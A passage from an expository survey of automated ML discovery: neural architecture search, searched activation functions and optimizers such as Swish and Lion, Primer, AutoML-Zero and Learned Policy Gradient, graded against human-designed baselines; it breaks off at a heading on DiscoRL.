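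Yang and colleagues also compared eight search methods with the average random design on five image datasets. The search did worse in 13 of the 40 comparisons, and only one method did better on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain from searching was 0.69 points, while replacing a plain training recipe with one that used every popular trick improved the same random networks by more than three points. Much of the apparent progress in architecture search had therefore come from better training.

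### What the cells had in common

Even if random cells do nearly as well as searched ones, the good cells might contain something new. In *On redundancy and diversity in cell-based neural architecture search*, Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022) looked for it in more than 50,000 designs from the DARTS space, produced by random sampling and over ten search methods. They measured each operation's importance by the average change in accuracy from swapping or reconnecting it. Most operations hardly mattered. In 30 strong designs that they retrained, accuracy did not fall detectably until they had switched off about six of the 16 operations, starting with the least important.

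The operations that did matter were residual connections and separable convolutions. Human designers had already combined the two in a network called Xception. Of the top 5 per cent of designs, 98.5 per cent contained a residual connection, compared with about half of random designs. Separable convolutions split a convolution into two steps that require less computation.

Wan and colleagues then turned the pattern into two rules: include the residual connection, and otherwise use only separable convolutions. Two random cells that followed the rules had CIFAR-10 errors of 2.27 and 2.29 per cent. Nine published cells from sophisticated searches, retrained in the same way, ranged from 2.27 to 2.92 per cent. On ImageNet, the better of the two random cells had an error of 23.9 per cent, and the best searched cell had 24.0. The rules did come from studying thousands of designs that the searches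 had produced, so the searches helped identify which known ideas mattered most.

### Grading NASNet-A

NASNet-A came from one of the searches that used the most compute, and its designers tested it widely, so it is a fair case for judging architecture search by the five checks. The first check is whether the search space could express anything outside known families. NASNet-A fails it because every operation in the space came from earlier networks and people had fixed the outer structure.

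NASNet-A modestly passes the second check, comparison with random search and good baselines. After short training runs, the best cell found by reinforcement learning was more than one percentage point more accurate than the best found by random search, though Zoph and colleagues call random search "a difficult baseline to beat". A large NASNet-A with cutout had an error of 2.40 per cent, against 2.56 for a human design of similar size that also used cutout. On the third check, precedent, nobody seems to have published this exact wiring before, but all its parts were known, so NASNet-A is a recombination on the four-grade scale.

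NASNet's best result was that a cell chosen on small images also worked on ImageNet, in networks whose computing needs differed almost a hundredfold, and improved object detection. Its search space had more lasting influence than the cell. AmoebaNet was found in the same space, and DARTS searched a closely related one. Wan and colleagues found that almost 80 per cent of the papers proposing new NAS methods at three leading conferences in one year used the DARTS space or a very similar one.

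### The case for the search space

One reply to the critics is that designing a search space in which almost every architecture works well is itself an achievement. Zoph and colleagues called the space, not the search, their main contribution, and Yu and colleagues agree that randomly chosen architectures may perform well because the space is well constrained. This is a good defence if the goal is just an accurate network, but it does little to support the claim that machines discover architectures, because people built the space.

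A stronger reply is that accuracy alone was the wrong test. People have decent intuitions about which networks are accurate, but much weaker ones about which of a thousand accurate networks will run fastest on a given phone. Hardware-aware search puts that cost into the score. The best-known product of this approach is EfficientNet, which Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le introduced in 2019. Their search maximized

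accuracy × (operations / 400 million)^(−0.07)

so a network that needed twice the target number of operations had to be about 5 per cent more accurate to score equally well. (The formula counts operations, which are only a rough guide to speed on a particular chip.) The search produced a small network, and a second, much simpler search found how to enlarge it: for each doubling of computation, multiply the depth by about 1.2, the width by 1.1 and the image resolution by 1.15. The largest version reached 84.3 per cent on ImageNet, matching an enlarged AmoebaNet with more than eight times as many parameters. Developers used the family widely, and Google adapted it for phones and for its own low-power chips. Its main building block was a human design, so EfficientNet combines recombination with tuning, but the gain in efficiency was large and people used it.

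### Architecture search for language models

Researchers soon applied the same approach to text. *Meta Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes *Hardware-Aware Transformers* as a search for versions of the Transformer that suit the speed and memory of different devices. Other searches, such as the Evolved Transformer and Primer, redesigned the Transformer's parts. Language models now also write new architectures as code. Researchers have mostly used conventional NAS to make language models smaller or faster. For example, Wang's *Elastic Architecture Search for Efficient Language Models* (2025) searches over types of Transformer block, their dimensions and the number of attention heads, and *LLMForge* (2026) targets language models that run on small devices.

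Training thousands of large language models from scratch would take too much compute, so several recent searches start from a trained model. Nvidia's Puzzle (2024) began with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It kept the order of the layers and searched for a replacement for each one that needed less computation or memory, such as attention with fewer heads, a narrower feed-forward part (the ordinary neurons that follow attention), or nothing at all. Puzzle trained each replacement separately to imitate the original layer and measured how much quality was lost. An optimization program then picked the combination with the smallest total loss that fit the limits on memory and speed. This method assumes that the losses roughly add up, but it makes a huge search space manageable. The resulting 51-billion-parameter model processed text 2.17 times as fast as the original and kept 98.4 per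 cent of its benchmark accuracy.

Jet-Nemotron (2025), also from Nvidia, used a related procedure called PostNAS. It starts from a trained model, freezes the feed-forward layers and searches only the attention layers. Full attention, which covers all earlier words, is slow on long texts. PostNAS first finds the few layers where full attention matters most, then compares faster kinds of attention for the remaining layers, and finally tunes their dimensions for the hardware. The researchers designed the only new component, an attention block, by hand between the last two steps, so the search mainly determined where components should go. The two-billion-parameter model matched or beat similar models in accuracy and generated text up to 53.6 times as fast, with the largest gains on very long inputs.

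Liquid AI, an American company, gave its search more freedom. Its STAR system (2024) treats attention, convolutions and recurrent layers as members of one mathematical family, encodes them as strings of numbers, and evolves small language models by mutating and recombining the strings. The family itself stayed fixed. The evolved models needed up to 90 per cent less memory than Transformers for text they had already processed, and up to 37 per cent less than human-designed hybrids, with similar or better quality. For its LFM2 models (2025), the company searched for designs that met limits on speed and memory use, measured on real devices. The winning layout combines two well-known components, with ten blocks of short convolutions and six of attention, and runs up to twice as fast on ordinary processors as models of similar size.

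The most recent case, Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), started from a parent model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token. The search derived a target size from the available memory, planned compression and expected workload, and reduced the model to 74 billion parameters with 9 billion active. At roughly two bits per parameter, the smaller model takes up about 18.5 gigabytes, which leaves room for working memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. As in DARTS, gradients train the architectural choices alongside the weights. A small network called a router selects which parts of the parent to mask, while the remaining weights learn to imitate the parent's outputs. The search can only remove parts of the parent, not add new ones.

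## Searched activation functions, optimizers and Transformer parts

Architecture search mostly rearranged known operations. Other searches keep the network's layout fixed and look for a better version of one part, usually the activation function or the optimizer. These parts are short formulas, so a search can build them from basic mathematical functions. Trying the result means changing only a few lines of code, which makes it fairly easy to see which finds people kept.

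### Swish

In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) looked for a replacement for ReLU. They built candidates from units of the form b(u₁(x), u₂(x)), where each u turns one number into another and b combines the two results. They had 25 choices for u, such as x², the sine and the sigmoid, and 10 for b, such as the sum and the maximum. A single unit allows at most 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 formulas, few enough to test every one. Several units allow about 10¹² formulas, so they searched that larger space with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. They tested each candidate by substituting it for ReLU in a 20-layer image network and training the network on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps.

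The best formulas were simple, with only one or two units. Six of the top eight new ones still worked in three larger networks, and the researchers chose this one for further tests:

Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(βx)

Here β is either a constant or a number that the network learns. With β = 1, an input of 2 gives 1.76 and an input of −1 gives −0.27, where ReLU would give 2 and 0. The curve is smooth and dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. As β grows, it approaches ReLU.

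The ten ways to combine two numbers a and b included sigmoid(a) · b, which earlier networks used as a gate to control how much of a signal passes through. Setting a = βx and b = x gives Swish, so people had already supplied most of the function when they wrote the list.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, using the median where there were three runs. The third column shows the best of six human-designed alternatives, chosen separately for each network, which slightly favours the alternatives.

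| Network | ReLU (%) | Best other human design (%) | Swish, β = 1 (%) | Swish, learned β (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 72.0 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Mobile NASNet-A | 73.6 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.4 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| Inception-v4 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 79.6 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 80.2 |

Swish outperformed ReLU on every network, by up to 2.2 points, without changes to the networks' design. But on each network, at least one human-designed activation function came close to Swish or beat it. Swish's advantage was that it did well consistently, while the best alternative varied from one network to the next.

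Swish was also not entirely new. With β = 1, it is the same function as the sigmoid-weighted linear unit (SiLU), which Stefan Elfwing, Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya had proposed for reinforcement learning earlier in 2017, as Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge. (PyTorch's documentation traces the name SiLU to the 2016 paper that introduced GELU, a similar curve.) The search added only β, and the last two columns of the table show that β made almost no difference. The values of β learned in Mobile NASNet-A clustered around 1. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) calls Swish the first activation function to come from an automated search, which is true only of the name and the version with an adjustable β.

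### From Swish to SwiGLU

Swish owes most of its present use to a human combination. In 2020 Noam Shazeer of Google put it into the feed-forward part of the Transformer together with a gate that Yann Dauphin and colleagues had introduced for language models in 2016:

SwiGLU(x) = Swish(xW) ⊗ xV

W and V are weight matrices, and ⊗ multiplies the two results entry by entry. Shazeer made the layers with the extra matrix narrower so that all versions had the same number of weights.

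In his tests, the loss was 1.677 with ReLU, slightly worse at 1.683 with plain Swish, and 1.636 with SwiGLU. A version with the gate but no activation function reached 1.648, so the gate alone accounts for about 70 per cent of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU. Replacing Swish with GELU in the gated version gave 1.633. Google's PaLM, Meta's Llama and most open language models since have used SwiGLU, so a function found by automated search now runs in a large share of the world's language models. Without the search, those models would probably have used GELU or SiLU, which is the same function as Swish, and worked about as well.

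### A wider search for activation functions

Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, replaced the fixed lists with any Python function that stayed within a limit on computation. They used AlphaEvolve, in which language models write the candidates, and started the search from ReLU. They scored each candidate on how well small networks using it extrapolated, rather than on ordinary accuracy. The networks learned simple mathematical functions on one range of inputs, such as 0 to 0.5, and then had to predict the values on another, such as 0.5 to 1.

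The runs usually rediscovered GELU or Swish first. That is weak evidence for the search, because both functions were almost certainly in the training data of the language models. Next came formulas that add a wave to a known curve or multiply the two:

GELUSine(x) = GELU(x) + 0.1 sin x

GELU-Sinc(x) = GELU(x) × (1 + sin(πx) / (2πx))

Ramachandran and colleagues had already found periodic candidates such as cos(x) − x in 2017 and recommended them for further research.

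Later candidates used statistics of the whole batch instead of treating each number separately. One of them, the Turbulent Activation Function, had an extrapolation error of 0.030 on the small tasks, compared with 0.069 for GELU-Sinc, 0.079 for GELU and 0.093 for ReLU. But its advantage did not carry over to any of the real datasets, and some of the most elaborate functions needed more memory than was available. GELU-Sinc, which would not have been chosen on small-task error alone, did best overall on four standard benchmarks. Its clearest gain was on CLRS-30, where networks learn to imitate algorithms and are then tested on larger inputs than they were trained on, and it did not lose accuracy on images.

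### PowerSign

Optimizer searches began in the same way. In 2017 Irwan Bello and colleagues at Google combined simple functions of the gradient g and its running average m, again with a controller. One result was PowerSign:

new w = w − η × e^(sign(g) × sign(m)) × g

The step is multiplied by e (about 2.72) if the current gradient points the same way as the average, and by 1/e (about 0.37) if it points the other way. The general version allows bases other than e and lets the effect fade during training. Rprop, a human-designed optimizer from 1993, also lengthened its steps while the gradient kept its sign and shortened them when the sign flipped.

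Bello and colleagues reported improvements on ImageNet and in Google's translation system. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, tested PowerSign on two newer image networks, tuning the learning rate and weight decay for every optimizer. The networks were 1.2 and 1.5 percentage points less accurate when trained with PowerSign than with AdamW.

### How evolution and people made Lion

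Chen and colleagues, also mostly at Google, thought the earlier search spaces were too narrow because a candidate could not change how the optimizer tracks momentum. They searched over whole programs instead. A program could have any number of lines, each calling one of 45 mathematical functions, and could store two numbers per weight between steps, as AdamW does.

1. It filled a population of 1,000 programs with copies of AdamW.
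2. It applied Real and colleagues' evolutionary loop, drawing two programs at a time and mutating a copy of the better one by inserting, deleting or altering a line.
3. It checked whether the child was valid and whether it computed the same thing as an earlier program. About 89 per cent of the programs were repeats, so a search that generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs trained networks with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them. Each test took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips.
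4. The most promising programs moved on to tasks 10 and then 100 times as large, and dropped out if they failed to beat the baseline.

The whole effort took about 3,000 chip-days. Unlike in architecture search, random choice did not work here, and the best of two million random programs was still much worse than AdamW. Evolution also beat a search that only tuned AdamW's constants, even though the tuning had four times as much compute. The search strategy mattered because good programs are very rare in this space, but evolution also started from a good program.

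The winning program was untidy. One line took a hyperbolic cosine and stored it in a variable that the program overwrote before using it. An arcsine and a step that clipped large gradients made no difference to the results, so the researchers deleted them. Three more lines together computed m / √(m²), a long way of writing the sign of m. The program also kept two running averages where one was enough, because two updates with factors of about 0.9 and 1.1 amount to a single update with a factor of 0.99. (The evolved constants were 0.899 and 1.109, whose product is closer to 0.997, so the standard setting is a rounded one.) After this clean-up, three lines remained:

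c = 0.9m + 0.1g

new w = w − η × (sign(c) + λw)

new m = 0.99m + 0.01g

The constant λ sets the weight decay. Suppose a weight is 0.5, its momentum m is 0.02 and the new gradient g is −0.3, with η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1.

- The mixture c is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.012, so its sign is −1.
- The new weight is 0.5 − 0.0001 × (−1 + 0.05) = 0.500095.
- The new momentum is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × (−0.3) = 0.0168.

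The new gradient determines the direction of the step, although the long-run average still has the opposite sign. A gradient of −300 would have produced the same step, because Lion uses only the sign of c. If Lion also used the second average for the step, the sign would have been positive and the weight would have moved down. Chen and colleagues tested two simplified versions with a single average, and both were less accurate than AdamW.

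Lion stores one extra number per weight, while AdamW stores two. For a billion weights at four bytes per number, that saves four gigabytes. In one test, training an image model required eight chips with Lion and 16 with AdamW.

### Lion's savings under closer comparison

Chen and colleagues reported that Lion used up to five times less compute to pre-train image models, 2.3 times less for an image generator and up to two times less for language models. The fivefold figure compares a smaller model trained with Lion to a larger one trained with AdamW that reached the same accuracy. On ImageNet alone, Lion raised one model's accuracy from 75.5 to 77.4 per cent, but only from 80.1 to 80.8 when the training images were also strongly distorted.

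Chen and colleagues' largest language-model experiment was less favourable to Lion. For models with up to 7.5 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text, Lion and the baseline had the same perplexity throughout, although Lion's models scored somewhat higher on tasks that gave one worked example. They note that Lion's advantage tends to disappear on huge, high-quality datasets, the kind leading laboratories use for training.

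Later tests on language models mostly gave similar results. In the comparison by Wen and colleagues, Lion was up to 5 per cent slower than AdamW, and the gap widened as the models grew. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so a test that used the same value for both would have been unfair to one of them. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimizers can flip late in training, when the learning rate falls, so a search that relies on short runs may pick the wrong one. The search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), for example, used runs of 500 steps and produced an optimizer that combines sign steps with terms from Adam.

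Even the strongest alternatives to AdamW look weaker under some fair conditions. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues found that Muon was barely ahead of NAdamW, which adds Nesterov momentum to AdamW. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) started AdamW and Muon from identical weights on two small language models and two image models. Muon won all 20 comparisons when both used the same amount of data. With equal training time, AdamW won on language because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the time. The experiment used small models and a basic implementation of Muon on a single chip, so the overhead would be lower in a large, well-engineered run. Still, claims that a new optimizer is faster often mean only that it needs fewer training examples, which doesn't always reduce training time.

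### Newer optimizer searches

In *OPTScientist*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents propose, write, test and review optimizers in a small special-purpose language. The language already contained Lion's sign step and Muon's matrix operation. The search produced RS-MR, which evens out the rows of the momentum matrix, applies Muon's operation, and then shrinks the update in blocks where it conflicts with the gradient. In a test on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, RS-MR reached a loss of 0.798 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.803 for Muon, 0.898 for AdamW and 0.920 for Lion.

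RS-MR stayed ahead of Muon at every checkpoint, but its final lead was only 0.57 per cent. The comparison gives one score per optimizer and does not show how much repeated runs vary. AdamW's loss was 12 per cent higher than Muon's, a gap so wide that AdamW was probably poorly tuned for this setup. Lion may also have been poorly tuned, so its low score is doubtful.

*OLion* (2026) introduces an optimizer that combines ideas from Lion and Muon, and reports lower loss than either on models of up to seven billion parameters. The comparison used the older optimizers' default settings, so it is open to the objection that Wen and colleagues raised against earlier claims.

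### VeLO, an optimizer without a formula

Lion is short enough for a person to read, and *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) points out that this makes it easier to analyse and implement. A different approach replaces the formula with a neural network trained to be a good optimizer. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) did this on the largest scale so far in *VeLO*. For each weight matrix, VeLO uses a recurrent network with 512 units that reads summary statistics, the current loss and how much training is complete. This network then sets the weights of a tiny network with four units per layer, which computes the step for each weight in the matrix.

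Metz and colleagues trained VeLO by making small random changes to its weights, using each version to train other networks from start to finish, and shifting the weights towards the versions that ended with lower losses. They repeated this on a wide variety of small tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months. VeLO needed fewer steps than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks, and less than a quarter as many on about half of them. Its only setting was the planned number of steps.

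VeLO's one setting, the expected number of training steps, can affect whether it reaches a target. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four standard tasks that resembled its training tasks less closely, with the setting at either the full number of steps or three quarters of it. On one task, VeLO reached the target training loss in time only with the shorter setting, and on another only with the longer one. It had the lowest loss on some measures, but it did not consistently beat five ordinary optimizers with default settings, and it did not train networks faster.

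VeLO also failed to scale. *Celo2* (2026) estimates that VeLO took roughly ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3, and reports that it stopped working on models with more than 600 million parameters. Celo2, a simpler learned optimizer, took only 4.5 GPU-hours to train and beat a tuned AdamW on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) improved Celo2, but Muon still had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion parameters. The learned optimizer in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reached a lower loss than VeLO on a tiny language model in the same training time, although Adam updated some of the weights in that test. Learned optimizers now take far less compute to train, and the best of them compete with AdamW, but they do not yet beat the best human-designed rule.

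### The Evolved Transformer and Primer

The same questions about scale and fair tuning arose when researchers searched for changes to the Transformer. In 2019 David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le at Google started an evolutionary search from the Transformer and scored candidates on English–German translation. The search gave more training time to candidates that did well early. Searches that started from random designs did worse. The search produced the Evolved Transformer, which added wide separable convolutions, gates and Swish to some layers. It matched the quality of the large original Transformer with about 38 per cent fewer parameters.

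Two years later Sharan Narang and colleagues, also at Google, reimplemented dozens of published Transformer changes in one codebase and trained them on the same tasks. Most gave no meaningful improvement, and the Evolved Transformer did slightly worse than the plain one. SwiGLU and similar gates helped. Most of the useful changes were minor or had been developed in that same codebase. The team mostly kept the same settings for every variant, so some changes might have done better with their own tuning, though a change that needs retuning to work is less useful in practice.

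In 2021, So and colleagues tried again with a search over the basic operations in the Transformer's code, which produced a model called Primer. Most of the gain came from two edits. One squares the output of ReLU, so an input of 3 gives 9 and an input of −3 still gives 0. The other adds a short convolution, which mixes each word's data with that of the few words before it, at three points in every attention layer. The team tested the edits in three codebases to check that they did not depend on one implementation. They reported that a Primer model with 500 million parameters needed about a quarter of the compute of the original T5 design. That design used plain ReLU without gates, so adding SwiGLU to it would probably have achieved part of the saving.

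Squared ReLU is still used as an alternative to SwiGLU. Nvidia uses it in its Nemotron models, and the NanoGPT speedrun adopted it in 2024, citing an advantage over GELU of about 1 to 2 per cent in a code comment. Newer designs such as Gated DeltaNet have short convolutions at the same points, though similar convolutions had also come into use independently of the search.

### Grades and present use

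| Find | Grade | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Swish | Rediscovery at β = 1, otherwise tuning of β | Very wide, mostly inside SwiGLU |
| PowerSign | Recombination | Little or none |
| Lion | Recombination | Google's ad system by 2023; common as a baseline |
| VeLO | Possibly a new component | Research only |
| Evolved Transformer | Recombination | Little or none |
| Squared ReLU (Primer) | Recombination | Some large language models |
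| Short convolutions (Primer) | Recombination | Some newer designs, perhaps independently |
| GELU-Sinc, RS-MR | Recombination | Too recent to judge |

SwiGLU is missing from the table because a person designed it. Squared ReLU counts as a recombination because Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield studied powers of ReLU as activation functions in 2016, and Primer later used one of them in the Transformer.

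Whether Lion contains a new component is harder to judge. Sign steps go back at least to Rprop, and other optimizers had mixed the current gradient into the momentum before taking a step. Lion differs in using one mixture for the step and another for the momentum it stores, and the tests with a single average show that this matters. One could reasonably call that a new component, but Lion has not become a standard choice. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the 28 highest-scoring language models of the time, and every developer that disclosed an optimizer had used a version of Adam, AdamW or Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls Muon the first serious challenger to AdamW.

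VeLO is the hardest to grade, because nobody can read its rule off its weights and compare it with earlier ones. Researchers had trained neural networks to act as optimizers since at least 2016, so this kind of optimizer was familiar even if this particular rule was not. Metz and colleagues chose its inputs, which include the same running averages of the gradient that Adam uses. VeLO still adjusts weights in response to the gradient of a loss, as every other optimizer in the table does.

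## Searching for whole learning algorithms

The optimizers in the previous section all took the gradient as an input. Some searches assume much less about how learning works and look for the learning rule itself. The most extreme search starts from an empty program, with no network and no gradient.

The idea is older than modern deep learning. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber began work on it in his 1987 diploma thesis, as he recounts in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026). The thesis applied genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, to itself, so that it would also evolve better ways of evolving programs. In 1992 he described neural networks that could inspect and change their own learning rule. In 1994 he proposed reinforcement learners that rewrote their own programs, with a procedure meant to keep only changes that raised their reward per unit of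 time. Schmidhuber calls the 1987 methods the first concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement. He estimates that computation then cost about 100 million times as much as it does now.

Other researchers evolved only the rule that changes a network's weights. In 1991 the philosopher David Chalmers wrote the coefficients of a simple update formula as a string of bits and evolved the string. His runs rediscovered the delta rule, a 1960 form of gradient descent for single-layer networks. In 1994 Samy Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier evolved an update formula for a four-neuron network, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

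### AutoML-Zero

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for complete learning algorithms. Each candidate is a program with three functions. Setup runs once and fills a small memory. Predict receives an example and writes a prediction, and Learn then receives the right answer and may change anything in memory. The evaluator alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, then runs Predict alone on validation examples and measures the loss.

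Each line of a program applies one of 65 operations to numbers, vectors or matrices. The researchers chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as addition, sines, matrix multiplication and random numbers. They left out derivatives, so a program has to build any gradient it uses from simpler steps.

The search used the ageing evolution described earlier, but every program in the first population was empty. In each round it drew ten programs, copied the best and usually made one of three changes:

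- insert a random line or delete one
- replace all the lines of one function with random ones
- change one argument of one line, such as a constant or the place where the line stores its result

Each task was to tell apart two kinds of CIFAR-10 picture, such as cats and trucks. The ten kinds in CIFAR-10 make 45 pairs, and the researchers set aside nine for choosing among the finished programs. To save time, they multiplied each picture by a random matrix that reduced its 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. Half of the processes used handwritten digits instead, for variety.

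The main experiments ran for about five days on 10,000 ordinary processor cores. In a competition entry, Real, Liang and colleagues reported that a single experiment included a trillion programs. The search could handle that many because it stopped weak programs early and reused an old score when a program's first 20 predictions matched those of an earlier program.

### A seven-line learner

One program from the middle of a run is short enough to read in full. In it, v0 holds the example's features and s0 holds the right answer, 0 or 1.

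| Function | Line | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | v1 = gaussian(0.0, 0.01) | Fills the weights with small random numbers |
| Setup | s2 = −1.3 | Stores a constant |
| Predict | s1 = dot(v0, v1) | Multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results |
| Learn | s3 = s1 / s2 | Divides the prediction by −1.3 |
| Learn | s1 = s0 + s3 | Adds the right answer, which gives a rough error |
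| Learn | v2 = s1 * v0 | Multiplies the error by the features |
| Learn | v1 = v1 + v2 | Adds the result to the weights |

Between Predict and Learn, the evaluator applies a sigmoid to s1 to turn it into a probability p. With x for the features, w for the weights and y for the right answer, the program therefore computes

new w = w + (y − p/1.3) × x

Gradient descent for this kind of model, which statisticians call logistic regression, is

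new w = w + η × (y − p) × x

so the evolved program is gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 and a mistake in the error. Suppose the features are 1 and 2, the weights are close to zero and the right answer is 1. The prediction is 0.5, the program's error is 1 − 0.5/1.3 = 0.62, and the weights become 0.62 and 1.23. The next prediction for the same example is 0.96. The true error is now 0.04, but the program computes 0.26 and makes another large change. Its error for a positive example can never fall below 0.23, however good the prediction is. The changes still point in the right direction, so the program learns.

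### From gradient descent to weight averaging

The first useful programs in this run were linear models with hard-coded weights, which did not learn. The search then found a flawed version of gradient descent, followed by a correct one. It later improved the learning rate and divided the gradient by the size of the input. Next it added ReLU and random starting weights, and then gradient normalization, which rescales the gradient to a fixed length. Finally, the programs multiplied features by one another, at first with a flawed gradient and later with a correct one.

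The final program has 16 lines after the researchers cleaned it up. It no longer contains ReLU. It adds random noise u to the features to get a = x + u, subtracts the same noise to get b = x − u, and predicts from aᵀWb, where W is a weight matrix. The researchers measured how much each part mattered by removing it, retuning the constants and recording the loss in accuracy.

| Part removed | Loss in accuracy (percentage points) |
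|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 4.11 |
| Multiplying features together | 1.46 |
| Gradient normalization | 1.20 |
| Noise in the input | 0.16 |

The most valuable part of the program averages the weights indirectly. The last line of Predict replaces the weights with the sum of all earlier weights, which gives the same answers here as their average. During training, Learn always runs next and restores the current weights, so the replacement has no effect. Learn never runs during validation, so the program predicts with the sum. People had used averaged weights since at least 1992, but normally as a separate step at the end of training.

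On the original pictures, the evolved program beat both of the researchers' baselines. The baselines received as much compute for tuning as the program did for discovery and tuning combined. The figures are percentages of correct answers on tasks with two possible answers.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.65 | 82.22 | 84.06 |
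| SVHN (house numbers) | 59.58 | 85.14 | 88.12 |
| ImageNet, reduced | 76.44 | 78.44 | 80.78 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 97.90 | 98.21 | 98.60 |

The gains are real, but neither baseline was close to the state of the art in 2020. Image networks had relied on convolutions for years, and the search space could not express them. Some evolved programs also computed their learning rate from an unrelated quantity that happened to have a good value on the small tasks. These programs failed on larger pictures until a person replaced the expression with a constant.

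AutoML-Zero's best-known result, the rediscovery of a two-layer network trained by backpropagation (the standard way to compute gradients layer by layer), came from a separate, much narrower experiment in which the search could use only the operations that such a network needs. A two-layer network with random weights had generated the right answers. When given one task, the search wrote that network's weights into the program. This no longer worked with 100 tasks, and the search produced nine lines of code that learned the weights of both layers. The result is still impressive because nobody supplied the order of the lines or their inputs, but the researchers acknowledge that the set-up favoured known algorithms.

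### One program in 10²⁰

Suppose each line of a program has about 100 options, counting both the operation and the places it reads from and writes to. There are then 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible ten-line programs. At AutoML-Zero's rate of a trillion programs in five days, testing them all would take about 1.4 million years. The true number of options per line is higher. With eight places to store single numbers, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 ways just to add two of them and store the result. But a good algorithm can be written as many different programs, because lines can often be reordered and variables can be renamed.

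Evolution can find such a program only if partly correct ones score better than wrong ones. Suppose every correct line improved the score by itself, and each mutation replaced one of the ten lines with one of the 100 options. There would be 1,000 equally likely mutations. At the start, ten of them would help, so the search would need about 100 tries to find one. For the last line only one would help, which would take about 1,000 tries. The whole program would take

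1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 2,900 tries

If three of the lines improved the score only when all three were present, and the search had to find them at the same time, finding those three alone would take at least 100³, or a million, tries. If all ten had to be present, the chance of success would again be one in 10²⁰.

Real and colleagues measured the same effect on problems so easy that random search could sometimes solve them. The task was to fit data from a linear formula, with or without an added constant. They allowed only the operations needed for the known solution and fixed the number of lines of code.

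| What the search had to find | Random programs that succeed | Evolution's success rate relative to random search |
|---|---|---|
| No constant, Learn function only | 1 in 10⁶ | 2.9 times |
| No constant, whole program | 1 in 10⁷ | 5.6 times |
| With constant, Learn function only | 1 in 10⁹ | 150 times |
| With constant, whole program | 1 in 10¹² | 23,000 times |

Adding one constant to the formula made working programs 100,000 times rarer. In architecture search, by contrast, almost every candidate worked. Chen and colleagues, whose search found Lion, later made this kind of space easier to search by starting from AdamW and supplying the gradient.

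### Learned Policy Gradient

AutoML-Zero changes programs at random. Another approach represents the learning rule as a neural network and improves it by gradient descent, the method DARTS used for architectures. Researchers have used this approach most ambitiously in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards. Most human-designed reinforcement learning algorithms rely on a value function, which predicts the total future reward from a given situation. They train it partly by bootstrapping, which means correcting each prediction towards a later one.

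*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) tested whether a search could find a substitute for both. Its agents had two outputs: the probability of each action, and a list of 30 numbers, y, with no assigned meaning. The learning rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), was a recurrent network.

1. Many agents each act for 20 steps in their own simple environment.
2. LPG reads the record of each agent's steps backwards. It receives the rewards, the probability of each chosen action, and y before and after the action, but not the observations or the list of possible actions, so the same rule can run in any game.
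3. For each step, LPG produces a number that raises or lowers the probability of the chosen action, and a target for y. The agent adjusts its weights by gradient descent to follow both.
4. After several updates, the researchers' program measures how much reward the agents earn. It traces the effect back through the updates and adjusts LPG's own weights to increase that reward.

At the start, y does not affect what the agent does. It becomes useful only if LPG learns both what y should predict and how to use the prediction. Having to learn both made training unstable, and the researchers needed several extra terms to stabilize it.

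LPG was trained in 15 toy environments, mostly small grids in which an agent collects objects. It outperformed A2C, a standard human-designed algorithm, in most of them. A variant that was given a conventional value function did much worse than LPG, so learning what to predict evidently helped.

The predictions resembled value functions. A small network could recover the conventional value from y almost as accurately as the standard method computed it, and could also recover values for shorter horizons. With a discount factor of 0.995 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for 61 per cent as much as an immediate one, while with 0.9 it counts for almost nothing. The predictions in y therefore contained information about values at several discount factors, whereas a conventional value function covers only one.

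The researchers then used the rule to train agents on Atari video games, which are far more complex than the grids. The agents reached superhuman scores on 14 games, but the rule still did worse than A2C overall. Performance on Atari improved as the researchers added toy environments, which gave them a reason to try a larger version.

### DiscoRL

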